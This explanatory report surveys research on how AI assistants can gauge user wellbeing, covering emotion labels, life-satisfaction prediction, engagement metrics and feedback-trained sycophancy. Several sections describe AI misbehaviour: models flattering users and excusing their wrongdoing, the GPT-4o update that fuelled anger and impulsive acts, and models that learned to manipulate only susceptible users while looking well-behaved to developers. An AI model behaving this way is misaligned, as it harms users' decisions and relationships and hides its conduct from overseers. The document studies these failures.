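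Li and colleagues asked people which emotions their own posts expressed, and the posts could be up to a year old. A woman who wrote "So happy for you!" to a colleague who got the job she wanted might well choose joy, because the post expresses joy, even if she had felt sick with envy. A model could therefore match the writers' labels perfectly, with an F1 of 1, without knowing what they had felt. A few writers also seem to have labelled their posts carelessly, and the researchers kept those labels, which lowers all the scores a little.

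The gap between self-reports and other people's labels is also wide in customer service. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 participants held 2,148 written conversations with what they believed was an automated agent. A person actually wrote the replies and steered each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending. Participants later labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and these labels differed notably from those of outside annotators. The two sets of labels agreed most on gratitude, anger and neutral messages. This is probably because people who are grateful to a company or angry with it tend to say so, while someone who is only disappointed may ask for a refund form without mentioning the feeling.

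Labat and colleagues also tried to predict a customer's next emotion before she wrote her next message. An assistant faces a similar problem when it chooses between two replies, since the better one depends on how the user will feel after reading it. Predicting the emotion was difficult for programs. The human operators had trouble too. Their apologies and expressions of empathy often left customers angry or annoyed.

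### When judges agree with one another

Researchers often have no self-reports, so they check a model's judgements against those of experts. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three experts, three models and a number of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, answered questions about the helper's replies, such as whether they validated the person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice.

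The study measures agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 if two judges always give the same rating and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Small disagreements lower it less than large ones. The median agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less and usually gave higher ratings. For example, experts thought a helper was dismissing someone's distress when he remarked that everyone wishes things were different, but crowdworkers variously took the remark as validating, understanding or encouraging.

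Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or practical advice, and less about whether a reply showed understanding. More troubling, the model's agreement with the experts on whether a reply dismissed the person's emotions was only 0.17, so a developer who used it to catch dismissive replies would miss many that experts would catch.

For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. Crowdworkers matched those ratings better than experts did on six of the nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. The questions included how far a reply would make someone feel understood, cared for or accepted. Experts agreed fairly well with one another about this, but their answers had little to do with whether the person had felt that way.

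Kumar and colleagues warn against reading too much into the crowdworkers' success. The crowdworkers and the support seekers may both have rated replies generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even if the crowdworkers had understood nothing. The experts might also be better judges of which replies are good for people. But the standard for whether a person feels understood is that person's own report. A model that has learned to judge replies as experts do could easily misjudge this in the same way they do.

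Judges can agree simply because they read the same words in the same way. If five of them read "I'm fine, just tired" as ordinary tiredness, they agree perfectly and are all wrong about the woman. A majority vote, which Li and colleagues used, cannot remove a mistake that comes from the message itself. The models in that study generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but they still missed about half of the emotions the writers had reported. Agreement with experts shows that a model applies the experts' standards, but only the person's own account can show whether those standards correctly identify what she feels.

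### Predicting life satisfaction from a profile

An assistant may also know facts about a user's life, such as her age, job, income and health. Researchers can test how much a model can infer from such facts by using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their lives and opinions. They turn each respondent's answers into a short profile, leave out her reported life satisfaction, and ask the model to predict it.

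Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, did this for 64,000 people, 1,000 from each of 64 countries, using four fairly small models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. On average, the models' predictions missed the person's answer by between 1.57 and 1.80 points. Ordinary regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact in the profile a fixed weight, missed by 1.37. The researchers point out that 0.4 points, roughly the gap between the least accurate model and regression, is about the size of the effect of losing a job or getting married.

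Regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the survey answers before testing it on the rest. The language models had to rely on what they had already learned about people in training. The researchers also asked the models for a number from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have added slightly to the models' errors.

All the methods, including regression, made their largest errors for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. Errors were smallest for people between 6 and 8 and rose again for those at 10. The language models' errors were more extreme than regression's. The least satisfied people are presumably the ones it is most important for an assistant to identify.

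The models also gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had over their lives. Three of the four gave too much weight to education, and all four exaggerated the harm done by unemployment and poor health. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models partly follow how people write about a good life. For example, books and articles often link education with success, but education is only weakly associated with life satisfaction after accounting for income, health and marriage.

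To test this explanation, the researchers gave the models fake research papers about imaginary habits. One set of papers linked hearing unicorn voices to a more satisfying life and having a dinosaur companion to a less satisfying one. The researchers then asked about people with habits that the papers hadn't mentioned, such as hearing messages from mythical beings. Three of the models adjusted their predictions according to how closely the wording of each new habit resembled that of the original two. When the researchers swapped the findings, these predictions reversed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions barely changed. The experiment shows that similar wording can raise or lower a prediction, but because the habits were imaginary, it can't show how much of the error about real people comes from wording.

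In September 2026, Powdthavee ran a larger test on newer models, reported in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*. It covered 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories, and the profiles included family, work, trust, religion, money troubles and neighbourhood safety. Powdthavee compared the spread of people's answers with the spread of the models' predictions within each of ten income groups. The measure of spread was the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. The table gives the average over the ten groups.

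| Source | Standard deviation of life satisfaction | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 2.168 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.642 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.021 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.977 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.945 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.898 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.864 | 60% |

Every model underestimated how much people differ in satisfaction, but the models got some broader patterns right. In the survey, satisfaction rose by 0.217 points with each step up a ten-step income ladder, and the models predicted a rise of 0.239 to 0.284. Satisfaction also varies more among poorer people than among richer people, and the models reproduced this pattern once Powdthavee had adjusted for the smaller overall spread of their predictions.

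When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles of 2,000 respondents, Claude's predictions showed almost exactly the same pattern as before, so the model must have picked it up from other facts, perhaps including work, education and hardship. But the models often misjudged how many people in a group were very dissatisfied, and that number matters more than the general pattern to anyone deciding how much help to provide.

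### Why best guesses cluster around the average

Even a perfect forecaster with the same profiles as the models would show the narrow spread to some degree. Suppose three people fit profile A and rate their lives at 3, 5 and 7, while three others fit profile B and rate theirs at 5, 7 and 9. A forecaster who has only the profiles minimizes squared error by guessing 5 for everyone with profile A and 7 for everyone with profile B. The answers run from 3 to 9, but the guesses run only from 5 to 7, because the profile doesn't distinguish the person at 3 from the others who fit profile A.

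The general rule needs only a little algebra. Let Y be a person's actual answer and P the prediction. Suppose the predictions are calibrated, so that people with a prediction of 6 really do average 6, and likewise for every other value. The error Y − P then averages zero at each value of P, so it is uncorrelated with P, and the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

Var(Y) = Var(P) + Var(Y − P)

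R² is the share of the variance in people's answers that the predictions account for, or Var(P) ÷ Var(Y). It follows that

Var(P) = R² × Var(Y)

and that the standard deviation of the predictions is √R² times that of the answers. For the six people, the answers have a variance of about 3.67 and the guesses a variance of 1, so R² is about 0.27.

If the true standard deviation is Powdthavee's 2.168 and a profile explains, for illustration, a quarter of the variance in people's answers, then a forecaster that makes the best possible use of the profile will produce predictions with a standard deviation of √0.25 × 2.168, or 1.084. That is 50% below the true value, a shortfall similar to what most of the models showed.

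The same reasoning shows what happens to an unhappy person. Because the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, the covariance of P and Y is simply Var(P). In a linear model, each extra point in someone's actual answer therefore raises the average prediction by Var(P) ÷ Var(Y), which is R² again:

average prediction = mean + R² × (actual answer − mean)

If the mean is 7, somebody at 2 gets an average prediction of 7 + 0.25 × (2 − 7), or 5.75, which is 3.75 points too high. Somebody at 9 gets 7.5, which is only 1.5 points too low. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a very similar curve, with large errors for the least satisfied people and smaller ones for the most satisfied. This pull toward the mean also explains why regression produced the curve. Powdthavee tried regression on the newer data as well and found that it narrowed the spread too.

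So a good part of the compression comes from missing information. Two women with the same job, income, health and family can feel very differently about their lives, for reasons no survey question covers. Some of the variation may not be predictable at all, since the same woman might answer 6 on Tuesday and 7 on Wednesday. The instructions in Powdthavee's test also encouraged cautious answers by asking for the number the person would "most likely" give.

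But the models also made errors. In the 2025 study, regression did better than every language model given similar facts, although it had also learned from other people's answers. The differences between Powdthavee's six models also need explaining, because they all saw the same profiles. If Gemini's predictions were calibrated, their standard deviation of 1.642 would mean that they explained about 57% of the variance within income groups, compared with about 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna. That 57% would be remarkably high for this kind of data, so Gemini may be varying its answers in ways that have little to do with the people in the profiles. Powdthavee collected only one prediction per person and left several settings at each company's defaults, so the data can't separate real differences from random variation.

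A system could easily widen the spread of its predictions by picking at random from the range of answers that people with the same profile tend to give, instead of giving its best guess. The predictions would then be as spread out as the real answers, but less accurate for each person. With the figures above, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would rise from 1.88 to 2.66 points. The simulated population would contain the right number of miserable people, but most of the people predicted to be miserable would not be. That is acceptable for a researcher who needs an artificial population to stand in for a real one, but it doesn't help an assistant tell how a particular user feels.

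### The very unhappy and the unusual

Compression causes trouble when a system acts on its estimates. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to offer extra help to anyone whose life satisfaction it estimates at 3 or below. If answers followed a bell curve with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.168, about 325 people in 10,000 would be at 3 or below. If predictions had the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.084, the assistant would offer help to only about one person in 10,000. Real answers don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact shape.

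The developer could do better by asking for the probability that a person is at 3 or below instead of a best guess. On the same assumptions, that probability is about 7% for someone with a prediction of 5.75, roughly four times the 1.7% for someone with a prediction of 7. Yet a best guess of 5.75 looks unremarkable and would trigger nothing. Powdthavee cites research in which language models described the range of a population's answers more accurately than they could imitate it, so they may be reasonably suited to this approach. The developer would still have to decide how many contented people the assistant should bother in order to reach one who is in trouble.

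A profile is also most misleading for people whose feelings don't fit their circumstances. A healthy, married woman with a good salary may be desperately unhappy, and the better her profile looks, the more the prediction will overestimate her happiness. The prediction would probably be too low for the locked-in patients who told Bruno and colleagues that they were happy. Powdthavee mentions evidence that language models have particular difficulty with individuals whose views are unusual for their demographic group.

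A friend can make the same kind of mistake, but it affects one person. An assistant used by millions may make the same wrong assumption about everyone with a similar profile. Developers are likely to check averages, in which none of these people would stand out.

### Differences between countries

Missing information cannot explain all of the models' errors, because the prompts in the 2025 study named each person's country and the models failed to use it. After adjusting for income, health, work and other individual facts, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. Mexico, Colombia and Peru were well above what people's circumstances would suggest, and Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were at the bottom.

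The models mostly predicted differences of at most half a point, and Llama predicted at most 0.2. They predicted no advantage, or even a slight disadvantage, for the three Latin American countries. Some of the variation between countries may reflect how people use the scale rather than how satisfied they are, just as two equally satisfied sisters might answer 8 and 6. But the models' task was to predict the answers, and they could have roughly estimated those from survey data on other people in the same country.

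Three of the four models had larger unexplained errors in countries with lower incomes, less development and less internet access, probably because these countries contribute less of the text that models learn from. Satisfaction also rose more steeply with income in the poorer countries than elsewhere, but the models predicted almost the same slope everywhere, which fitted neither group of countries well.

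Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to correct the error by telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that people in Sub-Saharan Africa tend to rate their lives lower than people elsewhere. This brought its predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe closer to people's answers but did not eliminate the error. It also changed the predictions for countries outside the region, including some in Latin America. A developer who corrects a model for one group of users would therefore have to check its predictions for other groups.

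Powdthavee's newer test instead compared countries by how quickly the differences between people narrow as income rises. The six models put 65 countries in roughly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. That is respectable, but a model could rank countries well on this measure and still give a typical Ethiopian far too high a score.

### How much more information would help

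The models in these studies saw only one post, transcript or profile per person. An assistant that remembers months of conversation should have much more information about a regular user. Powdthavee cites work by Stojanov, also from 2026, in which richer information about each person recovered much of the missing variation between people. The formulas above show how much an assistant could gain, again with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.168.

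| Share of variance explained (R²) | Standard deviation of predictions | Average prediction for someone at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.08 | 5.75 |
| 0.50 | 1.53 | 4.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.88 | 3.25 |

Even an assistant that explained half of the variance in people's answers would, on average, place a very unhappy person only slightly below the middle of the scale. Explaining three-quarters would be extraordinary if people's own answers vary from day to day.

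How much a long history helps depends on what it contains. If the woman usually writes long, cheerful messages in the afternoon, five flat words at midnight are a clear change, and an assistant that remembers her earlier messages could notice it. If she has said she was fine in every conversation for a year, the assistant learns very little from the fiftieth that it didn't learn from the first. Her circumstances may also have changed since she last mentioned them, so the assistant may be drawing conclusions from a job or a marriage she no longer has.

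Researchers have to withhold the most useful information from a model to test it fairly. Powdthavee removed each person's life satisfaction from the profiles, along with their answer to a separate question about how happy they were, because that answer could have revealed their life satisfaction. An assistant, unlike a model in such a test, can ask people how happy they are.

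## What clicks, ratings and return visits say about wellbeing

Companies rarely ask users how happy they are, but they record a lot about what users do. The woman with the resignation letter may copy the draft, press thumbs-up, send a second message or open the assistant again the next night. Developers use records of such actions to decide which replies, posts or videos people should get more of.

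If the woman could have had reply B but took reply A, she presumably prefers A. Economists call this revealed preference, an idea Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. Unlike answers to questions, choices don't depend on her memory, on how she uses a scale from 0 to 10, or on whether she minds admitting that she is sad, and recording them takes none of her time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) also notes that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than platforms get by watching what people do. And a company that overrides people's choices is claiming to know better than they do what is good for them, which many users would resent.

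A choice is evidence about wellbeing only if the person chose what she really wanted, knew roughly what would follow, and benefits from getting what she wants. Parfit's addict, who strongly wants a drug that gives him no pleasure, is a problem for the last assumption. The first two assumptions are easier to study.

### Wanting one more

Kleinberg and colleagues compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped somebody would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform aims only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes that what people do is what they want to do.

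In the model, each user has two sets of preferences. Her impulsive preferences depend only on the item in front of her, such as a post or a video. Her considered preferences are those she has when she looks ahead and compares the item with other uses of her time, and the model assumes these are what she really wants. After each item, she moves on to the next impulsively, before she has thought about it, with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. With probability q, she is still interested in seeing more on reflection. While her interest lasts, each item is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere.

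Her considered interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these gives her a net benefit of v − W. After that she gains nothing from the content, but impulse keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the two parts together gives:

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

considered benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants to see five items on average. The platform then makes its content harder to stop viewing but no better.

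| Moreishness (p) | Average items seen | Considered benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, she goes from five items to nine while her benefit falls from 10 to 6. At 0.92, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away, so she stops coming. A platform that looks only at the middle column sees steady progress until she suddenly quits. She spends the most time on the platform when p is 10/11, where she sees 15 items and her benefit is zero.

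The time she spends on the platform doesn't by itself show whether the content is getting better or just harder to put down. If p had stayed at 0 and q had risen to 8/9, she would also have seen nine items on average, but her benefit would have been 18 instead of 6.

Time spent can mislead even if nobody acts on impulse. Suppose one series takes ten videos to explain what another explains in five. With q at 0.9, v at only 1.8 and p at 0, she watches twice as many videos as in the first row of the table and benefits less, 8 against 10. An assistant that gave half an answer and waited for the next question would look more engaging for the same reason.

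In this model, return visits are better evidence than time spent, because the user decides on reflection whether to visit. If she comes back, she expects to gain something. But she would come back at both p = 0 and p = 0.9, though her benefit differs tenfold between them. Real people also open apps out of habit, which the model leaves out.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement, meaning how much people use a product, comes close to maximizing benefit if none of the content strongly tempts people to keep going and all of it has roughly equal value. More tempting content may also be more valuable, in which case some extra temptation can leave the user better off. To find out which situation it is in, a platform could survey a small number of users about how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they did stay. It shouldn't simply minimize the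 difference, though, since people who never visit won't regret time spent on the platform but won't benefit from it either.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets shuffled together and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

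The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| How favourably the reader felt about political opponents | −0.17 |

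Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the unranked one, but they liked its political tweets less, and those tweets were considerably angrier. Experiments inside Twitter had already shown that ranking by engagement makes people spend more time on the platform. So for political tweets at least, an algorithm that increased use was showing people things they said they didn't want.

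Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, keeping the ten that each person rated highest out of roughly 20. These tweets were less angry and made readers happier. But political tone improved almost entirely because the ranking removed tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. This may partly be because the pool was small and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of it. People may also want to read these attacks, even on reflection.

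The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covered one moment in each person's feed. It also compared one proxy for wellbeing with another, since people may want to see more tweets of some kind without being better off for seeing them.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) suggests why engagement doesn't match what people want on reflection. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so an algorithm that learns to predict behaviour learns mostly about fast reactions. It then shows people more of what provokes those reactions, and their responses become its next training data.

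Lerman also describes MusicLab, an experiment in which visitors to a website could download songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few got far more downloads than the rest, and which songs these were varied widely between identical copies of the site. Each song's quality, as measured by a control group, was a poor guide to its popularity. People's clicks depend partly on what they are shown and how prominently, so a million clicks may contain much less information than a million independent judgements.

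### The same choices from opposite desires

Even if a company could perfectly predict what a person would do in any situation, it could not work out what she wants from that alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They explain behaviour by two things that nobody can observe. A reward function R gives the value she places on each action in each situation. A planner turns those values into actions, and it includes her intelligence, her habits and all her biases. A planner that always picks the action with the highest value under R behaves exactly like one that always picks the lowest value under −R. For instance, say the woman always chooses a reply that praises her over one that asks a useful question. At least three explanations fit:

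| Explanation | Value of praise | Value of the question | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes praise and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Highest value |
| She dislikes praise and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Lowest value |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Always takes the praise |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because each explanation would fit anything else she does. Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both her values and her way of choosing adds almost nothing to the program, so "dislikes praise and chooses badly" is about as simple as "likes praise and chooses well".

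An explanation of a person's behaviour in which she has no preferences is probably simpler than the true one. The true one has to describe her biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the first is simpler and don't claim to have proved it. They do show that, whatever a system does for her, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its action at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

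Nobody seriously believes that the woman hates every reply she picks, but her choices alone don't rule it out. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what human beings want and how they err. A machine would need some of these assumptions too. One candidate is that people choose rationally, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider acceptable in many cases.

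Someone who opens an app 40 times a day may love it or may be unable to stop, and the log looks the same either way. The company can ask which is true, but the person's answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires an assumption about when people tell the truth.

The usual formula for reward models makes an assumption of this kind. It treats raters as noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the reply that is better for them and make random mistakes, which become rarer as the difference between the replies grows. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's mistakes are often systematic, and that a method designed for random mistakes will misinterpret them. If most raters choose praise over a useful question, the reward model scores praise higher, whether the praise helped them or they just share a weakness for it.

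### How a thumbs-up becomes flattery

Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the evidence does not justify. Preference-based training can produce it even if no developer wants it. If enough users press thumbs-up when the model tells them they are brave to resign, it will also say this to people whose resignation is a mistake.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, stress the difference between what people say they want from AI and what they approve of in the moment. People say they want accuracy and honesty, but they reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially when correction threatens their status or beliefs.

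In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

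OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good before release. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

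The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing that the new signal had trained the model to increase. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, a model that flatters more will do better in both training and the test. Only the testers' unease came from another source of evidence. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when A/B test results are good.

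OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret the advice they took, but not when they never find out it was bad. For example, a user advised not to apologize may never learn that an apology would have saved a friendship.

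### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice of this kind. They first found that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One of the tests, described in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all 2,000 posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault.

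The Decoder quotes a case in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was commendable and that it was unfortunate the park had not provided bins.

The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. The 2026 paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all, and the earlier version describes two in detail. In one of these, 804 people imagined being someone the Reddit community had ruled against in a dispute. They read an AI reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or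 non-sycophantic. All participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Sycophantic AI compared with the other AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologizing, putting something right or changing one's behaviour. The effect may have occurred because the sycophantic model's responses mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

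People also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a return visit shows that the user expects to benefit. Here people wanted to return to the version that made them less inclined to apologize. They had little chance of noticing any harm, because the person who might have told them about it was the one they had quarrelled with.

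These two experiments had no neutral comparison group. Everyone got advice from an AI, and in the imagined disputes the non-sycophantic AI told people that they were in the wrong. The gap of 2.04 points could therefore mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or some of each. A group that got no advice would help to separate these effects.

A comparison group that talked to a friend would also be informative, because friends often take our side. Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy against replies from strangers on Reddit and professional columnists, who have less reason to be kind. An AI may be much more flattering than they are but no more flattering than the friend a person would otherwise have called.

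This objection matters a lot for whether people should take a quarrel to an AI at all. It matters less to a developer choosing between two versions of a model, because the experiments compared two such versions. They show that ratings and intended return visits would favour the sycophantic one.

It is less clear how much harm the sycophantic version does. Straight after reading or talking, participants said what they intended to do, but the researchers did not observe whether anybody apologized. The evidence for dependence also comes from what people said about trust and coming back, since these two experiments did not track how much they used the model later. For people's own conflicts, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, and nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some of those who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for.

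### The users who are easiest to please

A system trained on feedback may also learn to treat some users worse than others. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Most of these users gave good ratings to good help, but a small minority rewarded replies that manipulated or harmed them. The models learned to recognize this minority from the conversation and give them the harmful replies, while behaving well with everyone else.

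An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 are susceptible. An honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 80% of all users, while a harmful but flattering one gets a thumbs-up from 95% of the susceptible users and 30% of the others.

| What the system does | Thumbs-ups from 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone the honest reply | 800 |
| Gives everyone the flattering reply | 313 |
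| Flatters only the susceptible users | 803 |

Flattering only the susceptible users earns three more thumbs-ups. Training may well produce this behaviour, since it pushes the system towards whatever scores higher. The developer would see only a slight improvement on its charts, whereas it would notice at once if the system flattered everyone, because that would be a disaster for the product.

There is less evidence from real users. The GPT-4o update showed that their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can help make a model sycophantic, but OpenAI described only the overall effect, not which users it affected. Memory is one way a system could learn which users are easy to please, and OpenAI reported that a model's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence that this happens broadly.

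Cheng's experiments suggest that the people susceptible to sycophantic replies may not be a small group. The effect of these replies hardly changed after accounting for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. If so, a developer who protected only users with an obvious vulnerability would leave most susceptible users unprotected.

### Where ratings and wellbeing agree

For many requests, a good rating is good evidence that the assistant helped. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) criticizes preference-based training but says it works well when people can judge success immediately, as with following instructions, explaining something clearly or writing code that works. A user who asked for a table and got a paragraph knows the reply failed and has no reason to say otherwise. OpenAI likewise says a thumbs-down usually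 means something went wrong.

Anderson and colleagues expect the agreement to break down when people ask about relationships, hard decisions or long-term goals, because what a user wants to hear then often differs from what would serve her best. They want developers to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested on later outcomes, such as whether the user regrets what she did or makes progress towards her goals. She could ask it to act as a coach that challenges her, and she could always overrule it.

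Kazeev and Phan point out that rewarding outcomes also has a danger. Patients who are overconfident in a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so a system rewarded for their recovery might learn to exaggerate how well the treatment works. They conclude that honesty has to be a fixed limit on what a system may do, not something it can trade for better results.

Ratings are most reliable for things the user can check at the time, and both technical and personal requests can mix these with things the user can't check. Code can work when the user tries it and fail a month later. Kazeev and Phan add that raters who lack expertise tend to judge an answer by how fluent, confident and long it is, so a medical explanation can get a high rating and still be wrong. Personal requests often include something the user can check immediately. The woman can see whether the resignation letter is polite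 and says what she meant, and her thumbs-up is good evidence about that. She can't yet tell whether she should send it, but the same thumbs-up will count in favour of a reply that encouraged her to.

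## Where feedback about wellbeing is missing

If a friend read the woman's resignation letter over coffee and called her decision brave, he could see her face fall. By spring, he would know whether she had found other work. The assistant gets no more information about her after the conversation ends.

During the conversation, the model can use everything she has typed so far. If she answers its draft with "I suppose so", it can detect the hesitation and ask about it, much as the friend would. But nothing she types changes the model itself, so the next person with a resignation letter gets the same model.

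Some assistants also save notes from earlier conversations. If she comes back in May and mentions that she is still out of work, such an assistant could connect this with the letter and be more careful about her next big decision. The notes help only her, and they contain only what she chose to tell the assistant.

The model changes for everyone when its developer retrains it using ratings and conversations from many people. For her message in May to improve the advice others get, somebody would have to find it, link it to a reply from months earlier, and turn the two into a training signal. Anderson and colleagues say that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation changed what a user did or helped with her original problem. Privacy is one obstacle. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic,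 where some of the researchers worked. To protect users, the researchers had to treat each conversation separately.

### Late news and no news

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this delay by giving 200 people shopping tasks with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot that could see product features hidden from the shoppers. Half of them used a chatbot trained to please a simulated customer, who judged it at the end of each conversation. Shoppers rated this chatbot 3.74 out of 5 on average. After the buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average fell to 2.65. Given the chance to return their purchases, 64% regretted their decision.

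The other half used a chatbot trained on judgements that took simulated outcomes into account. Its initial rating was almost the same (3.69), but it stayed about the same afterwards (3.71), and only 23% had regrets. A developer who had only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer it. The purchases were imaginary, and the news came within minutes. News about a resignation takes months, and by then the developer may have trained several new models on the original thumbs-up.

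People rarely rate the responses they get. In *Reading Between the Lines: Scalable User Feedback via Implicit Sentiment in Developer Prompts*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks the programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, but a language model found positive or negative feeling in the wording of about 8% of turns. Programmers who later stopped using the assistant had tended to sound more negative, although the correlation was weak (0.15). A company that surveys only its current users will therefore miss some of the people it has disappointed.

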